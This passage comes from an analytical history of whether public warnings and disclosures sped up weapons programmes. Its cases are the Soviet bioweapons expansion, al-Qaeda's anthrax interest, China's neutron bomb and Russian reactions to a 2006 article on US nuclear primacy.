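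Nearly all of them named the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. He was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, and had impressed the party's leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up. Interviewees told Zilinskas that he wasn't interested in weapons for their own sake. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov argued that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make new weapons, so the Soviet Union had to do the same.

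According to Pasechnik, Ovchinnikov made the case in a memorandum to the Central Committee, modelled on one that a physicist had sent Stalin in 1938 about nuclear weapons. Pasechnik hadn't read the memorandum and was repeating what friends in the Academy of Sciences had told him. The date is almost certainly wrong, because Hahn and Strassmann found fission only in December 1938. Flerov's 1942 letter to Stalin fits better. The mistake shows how much the story may have changed as it was retold, though Ovchinnikov could still have written a memorandum.

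### What Soviet officials read

General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, was the chief advocate of biological weapons in the General Staff. Some of his colleagues thought them pointless for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. Nixon's announcement may have strengthened their case, since the Americans had concluded that such weapons had little military use. Smirnov needed evidence that the United States still took the weapons seriously.

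Zilinskas thinks two Western publications supplied some of it. The first was a speculative article about future biological weapons in a 1970 issue of an American army journal. The second was a 1977 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* by two retired Soviet generals, who cited American defence budget papers from 1963 and 1970 as proof of secret genetic work. He writes that both "undoubtedly" reached Smirnov, but the second appeared about six years after the decision. Smirnov could have seen the budget papers in time, though there is no record that he did.

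The 1970 article is a more plausible influence, because Soviet officers may have assumed that its publication in an American journal meant the US authorities approved of the idea. In the Soviet Union, an article of that kind would almost always have had official approval. The author was a doctor giving his own views, but the officers weren't used to a free press.

Published genetics can't have contributed much technique by 1971. The first paper to report joining DNA from different organisms in a test tube came out in 1972, so Ovchinnikov was basing his case on what he expected the science to do. By 1974 Western biologists were publicly asking each other to pause some experiments because of the possible dangers, and he could have made his case from newspaper reports. Western publications and lobbying about them therefore brought the expansion forward by perhaps two or three years at most,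 and not at all if Smirnov and Ovchinnikov would have won the argument in 1971 without them.

American disclosures were data hazards that helped the Soviet biological weapons programme with technical details, but the programme would have existed without them. Leitenberg says it gained after 1945 from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading scientist in the American wartime effort, and later from technical reports that the Pentagon published carelessly. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the joint history, adds that the United States declassified many more documents in the 1970s and tried to withdraw them in 2001, though some had circulated freely for more than 35 years.

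### Whether Moscow thought the Americans were cheating

Soviet officials had reason to know that the Americans had stopped working on biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited former American weapons laboratories, which the US government was turning over to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret Soviet laboratories that the United States was still working on biological weapons and that they had to do the same. Some of the scientists found these briefings crude. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew the claim was untrue but didn't necessarily pass this on. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for projects they favoured.

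American deception gave Soviet officials some reason to suspect that the United States still had a biological weapons programme. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet scientists about American chemical and biological work. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, they kept sending messages through a double agent, claiming that a secret programme had survived. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages ended by the middle of that year. In *Polyakov's Run*, Garthoff (2000) asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

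Leitenberg concludes that the deception didn't influence the Soviet decision. He relies on interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, and on Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that don't mention it. The interviews are stronger evidence than the papers, since officials writing 15 years later had little reason to discuss the reasons for their predecessors' beliefs. The review of the joint history is more cautious, concluding that the deception may have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme. The two views are compatible if that belief was already convenient for the people who wanted the Soviet programme. The timing doesn't rule out an influence, because Moscow received the false messages during the months when Ovchinnikov was making his case.

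The argument that the ban itself made the weapons more attractive is stronger. Zilinskas gives six reasons for the decision, including the good prospects of keeping the programme secret and the hope of surprising an enemy that had no defence against the weapons. If every other state obeyed the ban, the one that cheated would have a monopoly. This resembles the reasoning in the story about Ishii, although here too nobody has found a document in which a Soviet leader sets it out. The treaty also made cheating easy, because the Americans and Soviets, when they negotiated the final text, removed the inspections and the ban on research that had been in Britain's draft. Without the convention the Soviet Union could have had the same weapons legally, as it had for decades, so the ban is more likely to have increased the programme's secrecy than its size.

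Private pressure did little to end the Soviet programme. After Pasechnik defected, American and British leaders and officials raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. The United States then pressed Yeltsin into publicly admitting it. The admission, and Western money for converting laboratories, opened the Biopreparat institutes to foreign visitors, but the three military institutes stayed closed.

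### Zawahiri's message of 1999

Al-Qaeda had no laboratories or trained staff when it became interested in biological weapons, and it left the clearest statement that warnings had attracted it. The statement is in a message of 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, to the group's military chief, Muhammad Atef. The message was on one of two computers that Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought in Kabul in November 2001. A thief had taken them from al-Qaeda's office the night before the city fell (ArtsJournal, 2004).

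Zawahiri had been reading a book on chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about such weapons since before the First World War, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", with its constant talk of how easily people could make them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* suggests that he may have had in mind the American defence secretary William Cohen. In November 1997 Cohen held up a bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of a biological agent could kill half the people in Washington. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, instead traced the group's interest to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995.

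This is the best evidence in any of the four episodes, because Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, at the time, about why they had taken up the subject, with no audience to impress. He exaggerated the role of the warnings, though, since he was a trained surgeon and the Tokyo attack had been world news. Bin Laden had also called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty in 1998, and Harmouch (2026) describes a "longstanding ambition" to obtain them. So the warnings didn't give al-Qaeda the idea. They seem to have persuaded its leaders that they could afford this particular weapon, which mattered more to a group with a start-up budget of $2,000 to $4,000 than it would have to a state.

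The books and journals Zawahiri then asked for had been in libraries for years, including *Peace or Pestilence*, which Rosebury wrote in 1949 to warn the public about biological warfare. Because al-Qaeda took so long to look, the argument that any interested party would have found the idea anyway is weaker for al-Qaeda than for the Soviet Union or Japan. Access to the literature didn't make up for the lack of specialists. Zawahiri dismissed his first recruit, a Pakistani microbiologist, in 2000, and the second had only a bachelor's degree. Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money, had also failed with biological weapons.

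Al-Qaeda's biological programme began in May 1999, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the American-led invasion 29 months later, in October 2001. If the warnings brought the programme forward by more than 29 months, al-Qaeda would have had no biological programme in Afghanistan without them. That is possible, because the group might otherwise have kept to explosives. The main reasons to expect a shorter advance are the Tokyo attack and bin Laden's 1998 statement.

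## The neutron bomb, 1977–1988: a newspaper report and a Chinese programme

A neutron bomb, or enhanced-radiation weapon, is a small hydrogen bomb that releases more of its energy as neutrons, and less as blast and heat, than an ordinary nuclear warhead. The neutrons pass through armour and kill tank crews, while the weaker blast destroys fewer of the buildings nearby. China's weapons scientists received the order to study the neutron bomb in 1977, the year a newspaper report set off an international row about the American one. The coincidence is only suggestive, since nobody has found a Chinese document that explains China's interest in the weapon as frankly as Zawahiri's message explained al-Qaeda's interest in germs.

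### An old idea in a new budget

Samuel Cohen, an American weapons analyst, worked out the concept of the neutron bomb in 1958. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb* (2017), the *Washington Post* described such weapons in considerable detail in July 1959. *US News & World Report* called the neutron bomb a "death ray" the same year, and Congress debated it openly between 1960 and 1963. In 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that its purpose was to kill people and preserve riches, and a Soviet colonel discussed its effectiveness in the army newspaper. The United States tested one in 1962. Anyone in Beijing who followed the foreign press could have known of the idea for about 18 years before the 1977 row.

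On 6 June 1977 the *Washington Post* reporter Walter Pincus revealed that the United States was about to produce neutron warheads. He had found funding for them in the budget of the agency that developed American nuclear weapons. The warheads were for a short-range missile called Lance and an artillery shell, both meant to stop Soviet tanks in Europe.

Accounts differ on how secret this plan had been. President Ford had signed a request for funds in November 1976, and officials had testified about it publicly in early 1977, though few people noticed. The historian Sherri Wasserman, whom the magazine quotes, thought the article disclosed nothing that officials had deliberately concealed. But in *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, a 1978 broadcast of the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Jim Lehrer said that officials had decided on the warhead in secret in the early 1970s,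 and that President Carter's new administration didn't know it was in the budget it sent to Congress. In the programme's earlier broadcast *Neutron Bomb*, Senator John Heinz said that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, hadn't known either. Both accounts can be right, because the concept was public while the plan to deploy it was in a document that hardly anyone read. The newspaper report was therefore an attention hazard, though it also contained the news that the Americans intended to deploy the weapon.

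### Beijing's silence and a general's poem

*Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (Ray, 2015), a study published by the US National Defense University, pieces together the Chinese programme from scientists' biographies, press reports and declassified American intelligence. Chinese newspapers covered the row factually. On 16 July 1977 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that Carter had asked Congress to approve production.

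Soviet newspapers and radio were denouncing the weapon at the time. In a Chinese-language broadcast on 13 August, Soviet radio demanded to know why Chinese newspapers and radio stations had "remained silent about the neutron bomb". They had covered it, including in another *People's Daily* article two days earlier, but had not condemned it.

On 21 September, General Zhang Aiping, who ran China's strategic weapons programmes, published a poem in the *People's Daily* replying to one by Marshal Ye Jianying, another senior military leader, on the importance of modernising technology. Zhang wrote in one line that neutron bombs "are not difficult". The next day the newspaper explained the weapon's basic features. Soviet commentators concluded that China had decided to build one.

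In 1977 the weapons scientists received an order to begin initial research. Ray puts the start of their work after the poem but doesn't give the month of the order, so the poem may have announced a decision that Chinese leaders had already made. If they made it before the *Post* published its report in June, the report cannot have prompted it.

Wu, Wang and He (2025), in *Zhou Guangzhao and China's endeavor for nuclear weapons science and technology*, give the most direct evidence that foreign reports mattered. All three belong to the institute that did the theoretical design of China's nuclear weapons, and He Xiantu worked on the neutron bomb himself. They write that after reports in the mid-1970s that the United States was fitting neutron warheads to Lance missiles, Zhou Guangzhao, then head of the institute, immediately ordered a survey and proposed that China develop the weapon too. Research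 formally began after his group had briefed senior officials several times.

This account is a tribute to Zhou, written almost 50 years later, and it gives no exact date. The Pentagon asked for the Lance warhead in 1976, so the reports may have come before the *Post* article, or they may be the coverage that followed it. The plan Zhou's group drew up might show which is true, but the Chinese government still keeps it secret.

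Zhou can't have learned much about how to build the weapon from whatever he read. In the 1960s his colleagues had spent more than half a year searching Western newspapers for hints about the hydrogen bomb and found nothing useful.

### Reluctant scientists and six tests

Several of the scientists thought the neutron bomb was a mistake. Huang Zuqia, China's leading neutron physicist, argued in a physics journal in 1977 that it had limited uses and wouldn't work against tanks with special armour. Liu Huaqiu, who later took part in the tests, wrote a report on the weapon in 1979. That report is not public, but he published his objections in 1988. China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and a neutron bomb is best suited to stopping a tank attack before the enemy has used nuclear weapons. The Soviet border was sparsely populated, so there were few towns for a weaker blast to spare.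 The weapon also needed a lot of scarce plutonium and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and Liu thought precision-guided conventional weapons were better value.

The scientists also feared that the order would delay their most urgent work, making warheads small enough for China's long-range missiles. By 1980 Zhou and Huang had moved to other jobs, leaving the theoretical work on both projects to Yu Min. Both weapons needed a smaller fission bomb to set off the fusion, so his team combined the research and used the neutron bomb order to pay for work they wanted to do anyway.

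Ray's timeline lists five related tests, in October 1982, May and October 1983, and October and December 1984. The last showed that the principle worked, though the device wasn't yet a usable weapon. China then held no nuclear tests for 30 months. The Soviet Union began a moratorium on testing in July 1985, and Zhang retired from the party's military commission that September. In 1986 the scientists warned the leadership in a report that a test ban treaty might come before their warheads were ready. They had the report delivered personally to Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, and the party's Central Committee gave them funding.

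China tested a finished neutron bomb design on 29 September 1988. The Los Angeles Times article *China Neutron Bomb Told* reported the test some weeks later, citing Chinese and Western sources. The Chinese government announced in 1999 that it had mastered the technology. There is no public evidence that it ever deployed the weapon.

### Why China built it

Ray doesn't think any single motive explains the programme. In a set of slides, Ray rated each possible influence at each stage:

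| Influence | 1977–1979 | 1980–1984 | 1985–1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's security | Very tense | Very tense | Relaxed |
| Military value of the weapon | Debated | High | Low |
| Prestige | Very positive | Positive but debated | Negative |
| Demands on resources | High | Lower, because of the shared research | Low to finish the design, high to produce it |
| Political backing | Strong | Very strong | None |

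The desire to match other states' technology is the oldest documented motive. Deng visited the weapons designers in 1966 and told them, "What others have already done, we also must do." He didn't need the *Post* to know that others had neutron bombs. But this motive doesn't explain why the order came in 1977. Deng returned to power that July, after the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, and Zhang resumed his old job the same year. The row over the American weapon therefore coincided with the return of the two men most likely to want a Chinese one, and the dates alone can't show which mattered more.

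Soviet forces along the border grew to 54 divisions by the early 1980s, and China's own army was weak. In 1980 Zhang told a visiting American physicist that the neutron bomb was no use to the United States, but that China needed "to bowl neutron bombs over the Soviet border". The Soviet threat explains the work up to 1984 but not the 1988 test, when relations with Moscow were much better.

Ray also suggests that Soviet alarm made the weapon more attractive to China. If so, Soviet propaganda helped interest China in the neutron bomb. The dates fit, since Zhang's poem appeared less than six weeks after Moscow complained about Chinese silence. But Ray cites no Chinese participant who gave this as a reason. He lists the effect among the main lessons of his study but later calls the evidence for it inconclusive, which is the better description.

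Internal politics explains the programme's pace better than its origin. The programme advanced while Zhang was rising and lost its champion when he retired, and the scientists revived it by warning of a test ban. By then they seem to have cared more about finishing their designs than about the neutron bomb itself.

Three other nuclear powers had taken up the neutron bomb before the *Post* article. The United States tested one in 1962, Leonid Brezhnev told visiting senators in 1978 that the Soviet Union had tested one "many years ago", and the *People's Daily* reported that France had decided in 1976 to build one. Without the *Post* article, France's announcement in June 1980 of a successful test would probably have prompted the Chinese study, if nothing earlier had. The *People's Daily* covered the French programme that July, and another Chinese publication called it a way for France to seek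 the status of a major power. On that reasoning, the *Post* article brought the study forward by at most three years, or not at all if Zhou's survey came first. It probably had almost no effect on the date of the 1988 test, which depended on the fear of a test ban.

These estimates depend on the accuracy of the Chinese accounts. Most of the biographies were published from 2000 onwards, soon after a US House of Representatives committee released the Cox Report (1999), which accused China of stealing American warhead designs, including that of the Lance neutron warhead. The Chinese accounts all stress self-reliance and never mention foreign designs. If spies did supply information, the biographers would leave it out, but they could safely say that a scientist had read about a weapon in the press. Ray couldn't find biographies of the programme's two chief engineers.

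Chinese scientists' publications during the programme can also mislead. In *China and the Neutron Bomb* (Stanford University, 1988), Liu reviews the American and French plans and asks whether China needs such a weapon. The summary suggests that China might not be developing one, although Liu had been involved in the tests since 1982.

### A weapon for the reserve

Liu didn't want China to produce neutron bombs, but he wrote in 1988 that it should research the weapon and master it "as a technology reserve". Ray turned the phrase into a general model of Chinese decisions, in which China develops a weapon to match another state's capability and puts off deciding whether to deploy it. The leadership gains prestige, avoids a lasting disadvantage, saves the cost of plutonium, tritium and missiles, and can start production quickly if the threat returns.

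Of the four steps of a weapons effort, China completed the study, the funded programme and the test, and stopped before deployment. But a rival can't easily tell a capability held in reserve from preparation for production. Ray points out that this can make the security dilemma worse, because foreign analysts know what China can build but not what it intends.

It is less clear why China stopped where it did. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, a review of a new technical history by the physicist Hui Zhang, reports that Deng and other officials decided against deployment because they thought a weapon so easy to justify using was at odds with a nuclear force meant for deterrence. They also cancelled two other kinds of battlefield warhead. Ray adds that a taboo had developed as the United States and France renounced the weapon. France did cancel its programme in 1986, but the United States had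 resumed production in 1981 and was keeping the warheads in storage. Deng's preference for spending money on the economy and his doubts about battlefield nuclear weapons are enough to explain the decision without a taboo.

The evidence for the technology reserve as a general model comes mainly from this one case. Ray accepts that the model doesn't fit the atomic and hydrogen bombs, which China built as fast as it could. In 2015 he thought China would probably keep missile defence in reserve or develop it slowly, and that it might well deploy anti-satellite weapons. In his slides he calls the model unlikely to fit hypersonic gliders, and China displayed a missile with one at a parade in 2019.

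### Protest and postponement in the West

In the United States and Europe, the same publicity held the weapon back. Brown later said that without Pincus's articles the army would have deployed the warheads "and nobody would have noticed". He had a point, since the plan had passed through two earlier administrations without public argument.

The Soviet government joined the protests and tried to enlarge them. The Press (1977), a New Zealand newspaper, carried a Soviet news agency's complaint that Carter's approval of neutron warheads didn't fit his talk of peace and disarmament. Soviet leaders also called the weapon the "perfect capitalist bomb" because it killed people and left property standing. According to Ray, Harold Brown had coined the phrase while directing an American weapons laboratory. In December 1977 Brezhnev proposed that the Soviet Union and the United States both renounce the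 weapon, and threatened to produce it if the Americans refused. The CIA and an American government working group later documented secret Soviet support for the campaign, but they had an interest in making it look foreign. Many Europeans objected to nuclear shells on their own territory without Soviet prompting.

American opinion also moved against the weapon. In August 1977 a poll found 44 per cent in favour of building it and 37 per cent against, and by 1978 opposition had reached 47 per cent. The protest didn't sway Congress, which authorised and funded production in November 1977 with little debate, but it did sway Carter and the allied governments, who each wanted the other to take the blame. Carter wanted the Europeans to commit to deployment before he ordered production, and they wanted him to order production first. By March 1978 negotiators had a compromise, but Carter thought the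 European assurances too vague and cancelled the meeting that was to announce it.

On 7 April 1978 Carter deferred production. The Pentagon kept modernising the Lance warhead and the artillery shell so that it could add the neutron components later. Officials told the *New York Times* that Carter had been uneasy about the weapon from the start. But he might never have had to make a decision if Pincus hadn't drawn attention to the budget.

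While seeking the presidency, Ronald Reagan called the neutron bomb a possible "ideal deterrent" (Biddle, 1981, *Neutron Bomb*). In August 1981, as president, he ordered production but kept the warheads in the United States, which spared the allies another argument. Publicity delayed American production by about three years and four months, and it probably did more than anything else to keep the weapon out of Europe. In this report's terms, the advance was negative for the United States, where the disclosure appeared. However, the protest did not remove the older nuclear warheads from West Germany, and the Soviet Union kept deploying its new SS-20 missiles, which could reach all of western Europe.

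Carter's postponement had no visible effect on the Chinese programme. In May 1978 China's foreign minister, Huang Hua, complained to Carter's national security adviser that the Americans had given way without getting any concession from Moscow. The Soviet Union ran tests in the early 1980s to simulate the effects of an American neutron bomb. According to a CIA report of 2000, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine, these tests led to a very small warhead with enhanced radiation, which Russia inherited. By then Russia's army was the weaker one, and the CIA thought Russia wanted such a warhead because it feared a war on its own soil.

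## Nuclear primacy, 2006: an academic article and the Russian and Chinese reactions

In *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy*, the American political scientists Lieber and Press (2006) argued that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy the long-range nuclear weapons of Russia or China in a surprise attack. They used unclassified data and standard formulas, and their article alarmed Moscow. It appeared in the March/April issue of *Foreign Affairs*, the leading American magazine on foreign policy.

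A first strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before it can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever survives. Under mutual assured destruction, two enemies can each count on a second strike, so neither can start a nuclear war without being devastated itself. Lieber and Press say that a state has nuclear primacy when it can destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces and so rule out retaliation. They argue that the United States had primacy over the Soviet Union in the 1950s, lost it in the early 1960s and was close to regaining it by 2006. A claim like this is especially likely to set off the security dilemma.

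### A simulated attack on Russia

Lieber and Press first described how American nuclear forces had improved since the Cold War while Russia's had weakened. The United States had put more accurate missiles on its submarines, armed many of those missiles with more powerful warheads, and moved more of the submarines to the Pacific. Its B-52 bombers now carried cruise missiles that Russian radar would probably miss. Russia had lost 80 per cent of its missile submarines, and the remaining nine made about two patrols a year between them, down from 60 in 1990. Russian satellites couldn't reliably detect missiles launched from American submarines, and Russia's ground radars had a gap facing the Pacific.

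Lieber and Press then ran a computer model of an American attack. They aimed the most accurate weapons at the hardest targets and the fastest-arriving ones at the Russian forces that could react most quickly. Every Russian weapon system got at least one submarine-launched warhead or cruise missile, so that Russia's leaders would have almost no warning. *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), an exchange of letters with Lieber and Press, puts the attack at 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, or about 3.6 per target.

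In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. It still succeeded when the authors assumed that American weapons were 20 per cent less accurate, or only 70 per cent reliable, or that Russian silos were 50 per cent harder to destroy. They added that a real attack would involve many uncertainties and was unlikely to happen.

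Simple arithmetic shows why the shrinking of Russia's arsenal mattered so much to the result. Russia had almost 1,300 intercontinental missiles in 1990, and Lieber and Press thought it might have as few as 150 by 2010. If each American warhead independently has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, a missile survives two warheads one time in 100 and three one time in 1,000.

| Russian missiles | Warheads aimed at each | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
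|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 2 | 13 | almost zero |
| 1,300 | 3 | 1.3 | 27% |
| 150 | 2 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 150 | 3 | 0.15 | 86% |

The 90 per cent figure is invented, and Lieber and Press's own calculation was more detailed, but the pattern holds for any similar figure. The attacker needs 3,900 warheads for a poor chance of destroying all of 1,300 missiles, and 450 for a good chance of destroying all of 150.

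### What the model took for granted

In *Open to question*, Pavel Podvig (2006), an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, disputed the evidence of Russian decline. He pointed out that the United States had also cut its bombers by 66 per cent and its intercontinental missiles by half since the Cold War. Russian missiles that had spent 25 years or more in their silos still worked when tested. The Topol-M, Russia's newest land-based missile, had failed only one of 15 flight tests. About half of the 150 missiles that Russia might keep would travel on road vehicles and would have a good chance of surviving if their crews took them out of their bases. Podvig also thought the radar gap mattered little, because missiles launched from the Pacific couldn't reach all the targets that a first strike had to destroy.

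Lieber and Press accepted that the gap might be smaller than they had believed, but answered that the United States could still use Pacific submarines against targets in the east and stealth aircraft against those in the west, which would leave Russia's leaders a few minutes at most. They had relied on interviews with experts for their claim that all the mobile missiles were sometimes in their bases, and they noted that Podvig had made a similar assumption in a draft paper. The two sides were closer on this point than their language suggests, and neither had good data on how often the missiles went out.

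James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School, one of the letter-writers, objected that the authors had settled the outcome in advance by assuming that Russia wouldn't notice the attack in time. This is the most damaging criticism. The tests of accuracy, reliability and silo hardness varied how well the weapons worked, and in the table above each missile's chance of survival is independent of the others. Warning, by contrast, would save many missiles at once. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that Russia notices in time and launches all 150. With three warheads aimed at each missile, the chance of complete success falls only from 86 to 82 per cent, but the average number of missiles that escape destruction rises from 0.15 to about 7.6. An American president would care about the second number, since each of those missiles could destroy a city.

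Both sides agreed that a surprise attack was very unlikely and that in a crisis Russia could send its submarines to sea and disperse its mobile missiles. Wirtz concluded that the opportunity to strike would disappear just when anyone might want to use it. Lieber and Press replied that great powers don't usually leave their forces open to surprise, least of all Russia, which Germany had surprised in June 1941. Their case was stronger for China, which had 18 missiles that could reach the United States, all in fixed positions. The warheads were in storage and the fuel tanks were empty, and fuelling took about two hours.

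The model is fair evidence that Russia's forces were vulnerable on an ordinary day, but it does little to show that an American government could have relied on that vulnerability.

### March and April in Moscow

Lieber and Press's study was public before *Foreign Affairs* printed a shorter version. In January, *The Perils of Nuclear Primacy* (Schwarz, 2006) described the longer version and warned that American dominance might make the United States less safe. *The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006), the longer version itself, came out in the journal *International Security* in the spring. But Russian officials reacted to the *Foreign Affairs* article, and as much to where it appeared as to its content.

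The best source on the Russian reaction is the US Embassy in Moscow's *U.S. Nuclear Primacy Article Hits a Nerve* (2006), a confidential cable of 31 March that later leaked. The deputy foreign minister, Grigory Karasin, raised the article with the American ambassador, William Burns, on 28 March, and a Kremlin adviser, Sergei Prikhodko, raised it on 30 March. Burns told them that the article reflected its authors' views and badly misrepresented American policy. In public, the defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, called it "not serious". The commander of the missile forces told an interviewer that Russia could build weapons to get past any American missile defence.

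On 29 March the former prime minister Yegor Gaidar wrote in the *Financial Times* that the article had had an explosive effect. He said that even Russian commentators who did not dislike America took it for the official American position, and that nobody could have found a more elegant way to push Russia and China into cooperating on missiles and nuclear technology. According to *Beyond MAD* (Safranchuk 2006), a Russian analyst's survey of the debate, Gaidar also thought the article could undermine liberal, pro-Western Russians. Two days after Gaidar's piece, the strategist Sergei Karaganov suggested that the article's authors meant to provoke Russia into wasting money on weapons.

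Alexei Arbatov, a former deputy chairman of the Russian parliament's defence committee, gave American diplomats a calmer account on 28 March. He chaired an advisory group at Russia's Security Council and said that officials there were dismayed. Although its writers weren't well known, the article looked like a "semi-official statement" because it appeared in *Foreign Affairs*. Some in the Kremlin connected it with other recent slights, including an American accusation that Russia had passed military information to Saddam Hussein. Arbatov also said that if the United States tried to intimidate Russia by developing nuclear primacy, Russia would invest more in its arsenal. This remark was about American weapons programmes, so it doesn't show that he expected an article to have the same effect.

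The officials misjudged intentions. Soviet officers had probably made a similar mistake in 1970, when they read a doctor's speculations about germ warfare in an American army journal. Lieber and Press did claim that Washington was deliberately seeking primacy, but they inferred this from the weapons it was buying.

President Vladimir Putin held a meeting on nuclear weapons at the end of March. The Christian Science Monitor's *In Moscow, buzz over arms race II*, published on 24 April, reported that he had promised to increase weapons spending and do whatever was necessary to keep Russia's strategic edge. But his stated goal was to maintain "the minimum level of nuclear armaments required for nuclear deterrence". In mid-April Yuri Solomonov, Russia's top missile designer, said that Moscow would notify Washington within two months of key changes in its forces, which could include faster missile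 production and new types of weapon.

Arbatov went further at a press conference the same week and called for Russia to build about 30 Topol-M missiles a year instead of eight. He said in support that Russia had 39 per cent fewer bombers, 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in 1991. Lieber and Press had used the same three percentages. He may have taken them from the official counts under the START arms treaty, but the article had brought an old argument to a new audience. Vitaly Shlykov, formerly of Soviet military intelligence, thought the article had exposed Putin to accusations of neglecting defence and that Putin would now spend whatever was needed.

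### What Russia built

Russia didn't spend nearly as much as Arbatov wanted. It had deployed 42 Topol-M missiles between 1997 and early 2006, and it added about six a year until 2012, when it stopped at 78. From 2010 it was also deploying the Yars, a related missile with several warheads. In autumn 2006 Safranchuk still described Russia as investing only modestly in nuclear weapons.

The missiles that entered service were already in development or production before the article appeared. The first mobile Topol-Ms were already due to enter service in 2006. The Bulava, a new submarine-launched missile, had flown successfully in September and December 2005, but failed tests then kept it out of service for years.

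Russian experts had a different explanation for the new weapons. In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had strictly limited defences against long-range missiles since 1972, and it did so in June 2002. The experts told The Christian Science Monitor that this had made Moscow determined to deploy missiles that could penetrate any American shield. The withdrawal can't have started the Topol-M, which was already in service, but it better explains Russia's work on warheads that evade interceptors. Putin unveiled a set of new nuclear weapons in March 2018 and presented them as an answer to the American withdrawal. A public speech is weak evidence, but a treaty withdrawal followed by the deployment of interceptors gave the Russian government much more to react to than an article did.

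The two causes are partly connected. Lieber and Press pointed out that a missile defence too weak to stop a full Russian attack might still stop the few missiles left after an American first strike. Burns told Washington that the article played on deep-seated Russian fears about missile defence. So the article probably made the withdrawal look more sinister to some Russian politicians, four years after it took effect.

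If the article changed any Russian spending, it was most likely in the armaments programme for 2007 to 2015, which the government was completing that year. Generals and missile designers could immediately use a foreign study that showed Russia's weakness to argue for more money, but no known document shows that it won them any. The article probably brought no orders forward, and at most it brought some forward by a year or so. It clearly affected what Russian politicians said. Dmitri Suslov, a Moscow analyst, told The Christian Science Monitor that it had at the very least postponed any chance of talks on moving beyond mutual assured destruction.

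Lieber and Press themselves conflated rhetoric with spending. In their reply to the letters, they cited Putin's promise to spend more and Gaidar's prediction of higher spending as evidence that Russia was reacting to American capabilities. But Putin made his promise after their article came out, when politicians and journalists were discussing it, and Gaidar was writing about the article itself. Some of their evidence for how Russia would respond to American weapons was therefore evidence of how Russians had responded to the article.

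### China

The reaction in Beijing was much harder to see. Press noticed that the Chinese media were quiet, but he expected the government to respond more vigorously than Russia's because China was more likely to end up at war with the United States. Blair and Yali (2006), writing in the journal *China Security*, called the analysis disturbing. The journal belonged to the Washington-based World Security Institute, so their commentary is weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought.

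China was already replacing its vulnerable missiles. It had been working since the mid-1980s on the DF-31, a mobile missile, and the DF-31A, a longer-range version. Lieber and Press doubted predictions that the DF-31 would soon be ready, but China began deploying it in 2006 and the DF-31A in 2007. Their article, published in March 2006, can't have had much influence on either missile.

Tom Sauer, a Belgian political scientist and another of the letter-writers, expected neither Russia nor China to take significant countermeasures. He thought neither felt directly threatened, and that even one warhead certain to survive would be enough to deter an attack. Lieber and Press called it "a considerable leap of faith" to assume that China wouldn't build up its arsenal. For more than a decade Sauer was closer to the truth. Then in 2021 researchers studying satellite photographs found that China was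 building about 300 new missile silos in its northern deserts.

The silos fit Lieber and Press's prediction about how a vulnerable state behaves, but they are not evidence that the article made China build faster. A government alarmed in 2006 would be unlikely to have waited so long. By the time China built the silos, it was also much richer, its relations with the United States were much worse, and American missile defences had grown. Missile defences threaten a small arsenal more than a large one, because fewer missiles would survive a first strike to overwhelm them.

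The dispute over which country began building up first has continued. In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press warned that if American planners insist on aiming only at military targets, they will need a very large arsenal and will probably cause a three-way arms race. Critics replied in *Proceedings November 2023* (2023), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, that Russia and China had begun their expansion well before the current American modernisation. The dates support the critics if "modernisation" means the new American missiles, submarines and bombers, most of which haven't yet entered service. But American warheads had been growing more accurate since the 1990s, before the Chinese expansion began.

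### Whether the planners already knew

Lieber and Press defended publication in a letter to the *Financial Times* on 31 March. They wrote that Gaidar hadn't rebutted their main claims and was blaming the messenger. They argued that the nuclear policies of all three countries needed open debate, which required an accurate picture of the balance. Lieber said that they had expected controversy, according to *Professor stirs nuclear discussion* (2006) in Notre Dame's student newspaper, The Observer. Press explained elsewhere that they wanted Americans to weigh the drawbacks of particular upgrades, such as a new fuse that would let the most common submarine warhead, the W76, destroy missile silos. He thought such upgrades would push Russia and China to build larger forces and keep them on higher alert, so he hoped publicity would slow the race by restraining his own government.

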